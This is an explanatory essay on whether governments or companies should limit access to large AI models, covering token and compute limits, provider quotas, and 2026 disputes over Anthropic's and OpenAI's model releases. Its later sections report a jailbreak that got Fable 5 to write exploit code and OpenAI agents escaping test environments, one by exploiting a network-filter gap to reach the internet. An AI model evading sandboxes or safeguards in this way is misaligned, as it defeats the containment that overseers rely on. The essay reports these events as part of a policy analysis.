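# Should governments or companies limit how much people can use large AI models?

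## What can be limited, and who can set the limit

Large AI models are computer programs that answer questions, write text and code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run the most capable ones in data centres and sell access to them over the internet. People disagree about whether anyone should restrict that access, and who should do it. Some want the companies to decide who may use a dangerous model. Others want a public authority to license the strongest models, or a legal limit on the computing power behind them. Still others want access to stay open. They can easily misunderstand one another because "limiting AI" can mean capping how much text a customer sends, how much computation a machine performs, or how capable a model may be.

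### Tokens and compute

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) that a token averages about three quarters of a word for OpenAI's models. Companies measure the use of their models in tokens and charge per million tokens.

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training produces the model: software runs text through it and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or do some work. Both take compute, which engineers measure in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so a total such as 10^25 FLOP is an amount of work done, and FLOP per second is the speed at which hardware can do it.

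A simple rule links tokens to compute. For each token, the hardware performs one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. "In use" matters, since many large models activate only some of their parameters for any given token. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, which was Epoch AI's deliberately high guess for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. A million tokens cost:

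2 × 100 billion parameters × 1 million tokens = 2 × 10^17 FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a million tokens would take one chip a little over three minutes at full speed. Chips rarely get near their peak during inference. At 10% of peak, which Epoch AI assumes, the job takes 34 minutes. The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention requires more computation as the text gets longer, so long documents take more computation than the rule predicts.

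Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, counts two operations per parameter to run the token forward through the model and four more to work backwards and calculate how each parameter should change. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^25 FLOP would train the 100-billion-parameter model on roughly 17 trillion tokens. The same amount of computation would process 50 trillion tokens during inference.

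That is less remote than it sounds. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) puts the compute at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, again with 100 billion active parameters. On those figures one middleman's traffic reaches 10^25 FLOP in 25 days. (The paper treats 100 billion as an overestimate for the open-weight models of early 2026, those whose parameters anyone can download, so the real wait is probably longer.)

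### Use, computation and ability

A limit can therefore apply to use, counted in tokens; to computation, counted in FLOP or FLOP per second; or to ability, which someone has to test for. The same limit on computation can allow different amounts of use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 37 billion active parameters, so a given amount of computation produces 2.7 times as many tokens with it as with the model in the example above. Counting tokens or FLOP also doesn't measure what the tokens can be used for, so a million tokens of working attack code count the same toward a quota as a million tokens of small talk.

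Providers mostly limit use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists how many tokens per minute a customer may send to and receive from each of its models. Providers also limit ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes how safeguards on the company's strongest generally available model pass many biology and cybersecurity requests to weaker models. Providers sell tokens rather than computation, and their closest equivalent to a cap on FLOP is a monthly spending cap, since price loosely follows compute.

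Governments have based their rules on the amount of computation used to train a model. The main example is the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A developer may exceed either threshold but then has extra duties.

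An earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used both total computation and computing speed. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and separately defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed would meet that definition, and they would take eleven or twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. A limit on speed can pick out developers who could soon reach that total but haven't yet, whom a limit on the total alone would miss.

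States can also regulate models based on their abilities. Article 51 lets the Commission place a model in the stricter class because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute. A US government directive in 2026 went further and restricted who could use new models. No treaty yet limits any of the three, though several people have proposed one. The EU's law binds 27 countries, but they already share a legislature and a court, which rival powers do not.

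| What the limit applies to | Set by a provider | Set by a state | Set by treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use (tokens) | Anthropic's per-minute token limits | No example in the laws discussed here | None |
| Computation (FLOP) | No cap in FLOP; a monthly spending cap comes closest | Extra duties in the EU above 10^25 FLOP of training | None |
| Ability | Weaker models answer flagged requests to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | The European Commission's power to classify a model by its capabilities; the US directive of 2026 | None |

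The cell for state limits on tokens is empty because of how the rules are written, not because of which examples were chosen. Article 51 counts only computation used for training. SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the EU rule with a US executive order, since revoked, and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them imposes an obligation tied to inference.

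Ansari regards this as a serious gap because developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers. A model may answer better if it reasons for longer, or if it tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference through inference. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a measured case.

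Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, concede that a threshold based only on training compute could miss models that rely heavily on inference. They still defend it as a first filter, to be combined with tests of ability, arguing that models trained with more compute tend to perform better for the same amount of inference. That is a good reason to use training compute to choose which models to examine, but it has little bearing on how much people may use them. The threshold itself does not limit how many tokens a developer can serve after crossing it and meeting its duties.

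### How a provider's quota works

The limits on use already in operation are commercial. They apply automatically to requests that other companies' software sends to a model through its API.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, a customer opens an account as an organisation, and everyone in the organisation shares the same allowance. The provider then assigns the account to a usage tier. Anthropic has three standard tiers, Start, Build and Scale, and may keep new customers in an Evaluation tier with lower, unpublished limits. OpenAI's tiers are Build, Launch and Grow, and an account moves up as its total purchases reach set amounts.

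From then on a counter tracks every request. Anthropic's version works like a bucket that each request draws tokens from and that refills continuously instead of resetting all at once. The system estimates the input tokens when a request arrives, corrects the estimate as it goes, and counts output tokens as the model produces them. On current models, text that the model has recently processed and kept in a cache does not count towards the input limit. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million in total.

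When a customer reaches the rate limit, the server refuses further requests with error code 429 and usually includes the number of seconds to wait. The customer's software waits, then tries again. OpenAI advises adding a small random delay so that thousands of programs do not all retry at once. It also counts failed requests against the limit, so retrying constantly does not help.

The published limits are high, and they change. Ansari, using documents saved in May 2026, reports that Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, which is 43.2 million tokens, or about 32 million words, over a full day. By late November Anthropic had replaced those tiers. Start, the lowest new tier with published limits, allowed 500,000 input tokens a minute (720 million a day) for the Fable models and 2 million a minute (2.88 billion a day) for each of the other listed models or model groups.

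OpenAI has also raised its limits. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, recorded an increase from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute for the lowest paid tier of GPT-5. For a newer model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page showed 500,000 at the lowest tier in September 2026. A month later, OpenAI had cut its five paid tiers to three, with limits of 1 million at the lowest and 40 million at the highest. A statute that copied Anthropic's May figure would have held the smallest customers to about a seventeenth of what Anthropic offered them on its strongest general model six months later.

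For a small customer, the monthly spending cap is often a tighter limit than the per-minute rate. Anthropic caps spending in the Start tier at $500 a month, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so a customer who spent nothing on output could buy 62.5 million input tokens. At the full permitted rate, the customer would use them up in two hours and five minutes, then lose access until the next month unless they obtained a higher limit.

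### Ceilings and guaranteed minimums

All of these figures are maximums. Anthropic describes its limits as maximum usage, "not guaranteed minimums", and a customer well within its quota can still find the service busy. OpenAI returns a separate error, code 503, when a model is temporarily overloaded.

Providers sell guaranteed capacity as a separate product. OpenAI offers large business customers reserved capacity on a particular model, priced in dollars per minute, according to its *Reserved Tier for API Customers* page. This capacity stays available during peak demand and is added to their ordinary limits. Anthropic has had a similar arrangement, Priority Tier, in which a customer commits to a number of tokens per minute for one to twelve months and the company aims for 99.5% uptime. Priority Tier does not cover several of the newest models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

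A government that set a limit on AI use would only have to enforce it. If it promised every citizen a minimum amount of use, somebody would have to keep chips in reserve, and at busy times those chips would be unavailable to everyone else.

### Rationing for scarcity and rationing for safety

Providers limit use for two different reasons, and one is a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. The group stresses that this comparison is very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the average size of the models in use. Anthropic's experience is consistent with the estimate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an annualised rate of eightyfold in the first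 quarter of 2026. MindStudio, a software vendor, reported that Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding product after gaining the use of another data centre.

Customers can pay to exceed limits of this sort. On Anthropic's more expensive subscriptions, a customer can use up to half of the weekly allowance on Fable models, and can then either pay for further use or switch to another model.

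Fable 5.2 has safeguards against misuse because Anthropic considers the model capable enough in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to help someone build a weapon or mount a wide-reaching attack. In most of the company's applications, a request that triggers the cybersecurity safeguard goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and one that triggers the biology safeguard goes to Opus 5. Customers cannot lift the restriction by paying more. A security team or life-sciences laboratory has to apply to a verification programme, a form of what the field calls trusted access, which does not give users more tokens. Because these safeguards do not exist to ration computing capacity, building more data centres would not remove them.

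The same quota can limit misuse and protect capacity, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what it is mainly for. Anthropic gives both reasons for its API limits, and presents the low starting allowance for new accounts as a defence against fraud and abuse. OpenAI lists protection against misuse first, ahead of fair access and server load. However, its example of misuse is a malicious customer who floods the API with requests to overload it, which threatens capacity regardless of what the requests contain.

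## How the US government came to decide who could use new models in 2026

In April 2026, the White House objected to Anthropic's plans for a new model, and it was already hard to separate concerns about scarcity from concerns about safety. Early that month, Anthropic had unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of important software. The company judged it too dangerous for general sale. It let selected organisations test the model on their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing, and by the end of April it wanted to admit more organisations.

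Members of the administration told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan to expand access to Mythos, according to an anonymous administration official cited in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Lowenkron and Anderson write that the plan covered roughly 70 organisations, while The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives 120. Both figures could be right if adding 70 organisations would have brought the total to 120.

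The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, cited unnamed sources who said officials objected because they feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without affecting the government's own use of Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said on the record, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about giving more parties access.

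In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and updates to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on May 21, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the draft, PBS reported. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a later version on June 2 without a ceremony.

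### Executive Order 14409

Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending computer networks. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave a group of agencies 60 days to prepare a test and a procedure.

The test, which is classified, measures how good a model is at hacking. The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

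The order's procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who may get access well before a public launch.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to require a licence, but the disclaimer does not ban licensing altogether. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers officials hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

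### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a few Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and announced it the same day. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Commerce had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg published the text on June 16.

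Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's account, adds that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The definition included Anthropic's foreign staff at its American offices. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

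American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and so could not block only foreigners. Its other models stayed available. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, which would make a narrower shutdown easier in future.

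Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

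Anthropic gave more detail on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

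### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law. The first, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company that a particular transaction needs a licence because the item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the bureau had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

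The first provision is an awkward fit for the order because it covers military intelligence in named countries, while Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Two other things were new, starting with what Commerce controlled. It had previously regulated chips. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration soon abandoned, also covered model weights, another name for the parameters. Lutnick's letter applied to "the Mythos or Fable models" without distinguishing the weights from the service that Anthropic runs on them.

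The second was that Commerce treated access as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the "deemed exports" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule applies only when technology is released, and the bureau had long held that using software remotely did not release it. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule, in which the bureau explained that merely potential access to a technology does not release it.

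In January 2026 the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked the power to control it.

Commerce could argue that access may eventually give away much of what makes a model valuable, because a foreign laboratory can question the model millions of times and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule already leaves out finished programs, which raise a similar problem. An engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code.

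Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer about how to build a hacking tool might count as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That would support a control on particular answers. To justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

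Before the text was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". The essay in Harvard Law Review, written afterwards, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". These views are much closer when different users are considered separately. Commerce's case is strongest for foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights, and much weaker for customers abroad who type questions.

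On June 18 four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

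Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, is an American company with staff in Canada. It sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed.

### How access came back

Access returned in two steps. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15 and that senior executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, later met Lutnick.

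On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios quotes at length in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The licence requirement for Fable 5 remained in place.

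Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The annex is the firmest evidence from 2026 that the government decided who could use a model, because it lists the permitted users, is attached to a letter signed by a cabinet secretary, and is backed by export law. Reports about later models mostly lack comparable evidence.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, nearly nineteen days after the first letter. It restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations first, while it continued to discuss access for its other domestic and foreign partners with the government.

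In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, share new safeguards for testing, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. It published these as its own commitments, and some predated the dispute. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

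### The staged release of GPT-5.6

By then OpenAI had a similar problem with a model it had not yet launched. On June 25, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a few partners approved by the government at first. Axios relied on one unnamed source, who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

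OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it announced a limited preview, at the government's request, for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a public post that the company had planned an open launch.

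It is less certain how far officials chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' names. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of about 20 companies. A reported memo from the chief executive is better evidence than an unnamed official's account, but weaker than the annex to Lutnick's letter.

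The preview lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who told Axios on July 7 that the administration had cleared the release. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, saying that the companies alone decide when and how widely to launch a model. The official cited the disclaimer in the June order and said any testing or meetings were voluntary.

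The denial is accurate about the order, which created no duty to wait for approval, and OpenAI presented the limited preview as a step it had agreed to take. But the denial leaves out much of OpenAI's situation that week. Commerce had just shown that it could impose a licence requirement on a finished model within hours, and HSF Kramer warned its clients that the possibility of sudden export controls made it risky to stay out of the voluntary process.

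On July 17 CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was now dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report as saying that the standing lists of early-access partners for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The White House again called participation voluntary. The June order already allowed developers to invite officials to help choose partners. CNBC's sources added that the government had the final say, which no published document confirms.

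### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ended at the start of August. On August 3 a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been completed by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but would not disclose what was in it. The order required secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework, which the administration chose not to publish.

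The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to the arrangement. Everything known about its terms comes from anonymous accounts of the meetings.

According to accounts in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not define the last two criteria. Officials from several parts of government review a model for up to 30 days, and they asked for models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Axios could not establish which "trusted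 partners" would get early access, or whether foreign governments could be among them.

The framework does not cover open-weight models and expressly leaves them unrestricted once their developers have released them. Nolan points out that this exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some smaller American developers feared that the exemption could hurt them, because customers might come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed.

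People with different politics concluded that the administration had built a licensing system without calling it one. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argued that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every later developer and a stark contradiction of the June disclaimer. The second claim goes too far, because the controls rested on export law and the disclaimer covers only section 3 of the order. The claim about an implicit threat doesn't depend on the order's wording.

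### From September to December

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages too, but this time it gave its own reasons. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's internal safety rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch on September 3, explained that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed the launch for more safety testing once it saw that Astra might reach the Critical level.

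Organisations in Daybreak got GPT-6 Astra first. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while the most powerful hacking functions stayed with a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in a similar order, to a few organisations first and to the public soon after. It told customers in June that the government had asked for that delay, but in September it cited its own threshold as the reason.

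The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the day Astra launched, Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The ban came out of a separate dispute, which began when Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software. It restricts only what the Pentagon itself may use.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 for general use, with its safeguards against misuse in place.

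In early December the government reportedly extended its requests from releases to research. According to the news site Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team in contact with it. The companies had previously told the government about weaknesses they had found.

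On December 5 the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

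## The view that companies should set the limits

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the restrictions they announced on December 5, although the NSA had reportedly asked for stricter ones. The companies had made the discoveries and ran the models behind them, and much of the case for letting providers set limits rests on this practical advantage.

A provider runs its models on machines it controls, so every request passes through its systems. If hundreds of new accounts each ask for a piece of the same attack, the provider can notice, while an agency would learn of it only from the provider. The provider also already runs the counters and classifiers that a limit would need. It can also act quickly. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide on the day Lutnick's letter arrived, while the agencies working under the June executive order had 60 days to write a test and a procedure. And providers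 can revise a limit without waiting for a legislature, as Anthropic did when it raised a limit seventeenfold in 2026.

The Fable 5 episode also shows the limits of a provider's knowledge. Researchers at Amazon found the technique that got past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. Providers know better than anyone what customers type, but they often don't know who the customers are or what they will do with the answer.

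The governance researcher Toby Shevlane set out this reasoning in 2022 in *Structured Access*, when people mostly argued about whether developers should publish their code and model weights. Shevlane suggested letting people use a model without ever holding a copy. The developer would restrict what users can do and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying the model or working out how it was built. Both are easier when the model stays on the developer's servers, as OpenAI's GPT-3 had since 2020. Shevlane's argument was mainly about where a model should run and is compatible with a government writing the rules, but whoever runs the servers sets those rules until somebody else intervenes.

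### Choosing who gets the strongest models

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic was strict about who could use Mythos Preview, deciding organisation by organisation, but fairly generous about how much they could use it. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They shared a pool of up to $100 million in credits, then paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the full $100 million would buy 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens.

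In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list. Anthropic did not make the choice entirely alone, since it had worked with US officials for several weeks beforehand and the US government had objected to a smaller expansion in April.

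By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast was right, Glasswing could give defenders a head start, but it could not keep the capability rare for long.

OpenAI's Daybreak relies more on applications for access. When Daybreak launched in May, CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully gated. Under what OpenAI calls an "identity and trust-based framework", the company vets defenders, and its classifiers then refuse fewer of their requests. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) presented the change as a way to equip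 trusted defenders before attackers could use AI at scale.

Daybreak Blue covers work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works, and OpenAI keeps most of its usual safeguards for it. Daybreak Red covers writing code that demonstrates an exploit, and breaking into systems with their owners' permission. Organisations apply for a tier according to their needs and eligibility, and governments have a separate route. In its guidance on trusted access, OpenAI bars approved customers from extending that access to their own customers or other outside users. Without this rule, an approved reseller could give access to people OpenAI had not vetted.

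Glasswing and Daybreak restrict access by user, while Fable 5 and its successors do so by request. A customer whose question goes to a weaker model can still use the stronger one for everything else, so this limit is much narrower than a quota or a ban. But its precision depends on the classifier, and Anthropic's stricter classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests.

Letting companies set the limits leaves much to their judgement, as the timing of Fable 5's release shows. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic may well have finished the safeguards that week, but no law required anyone outside the company to check.

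Companies also decide which users wait when chips are scarce. Only the provider knows how much capacity is free at a given hour, which is a good reason for it to decide the order. But providers also sell priority access, as OpenAI does with its reserved capacity.

### Stopping their own training

A company can also limit a model before it is finished. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing it.

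OpenAI held back training twice in 2026. In July, its agents escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early results also suggested that OpenAI's coming Astra model might reach the Critical level. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

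The second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent tried other ways to search and eventually found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run. It then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested its defences further.

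For those tests, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of how agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1.

The September pause is good evidence for the companies' side. OpenAI found a fault inside its own network and stopped work on its most valuable models, and an outside regulator would probably have heard about the fault later. But OpenAI also set the condition for resuming work and decided when it had been met. Later in October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a review they had done earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that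 affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Commercial interest and the right to object

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argues that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he says OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. This charge is more serious than the general one that companies want to make money, because voluntary limits are easier to trust if outsiders can inspect them.

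Anthropic's share offering raised a related doubt. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. As the blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A company can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so the prospectus is probably a better guide to its plans than a speech. Interests also overlapped in Glasswing, because Amazon was both a launch partner and an investor in Anthropic.

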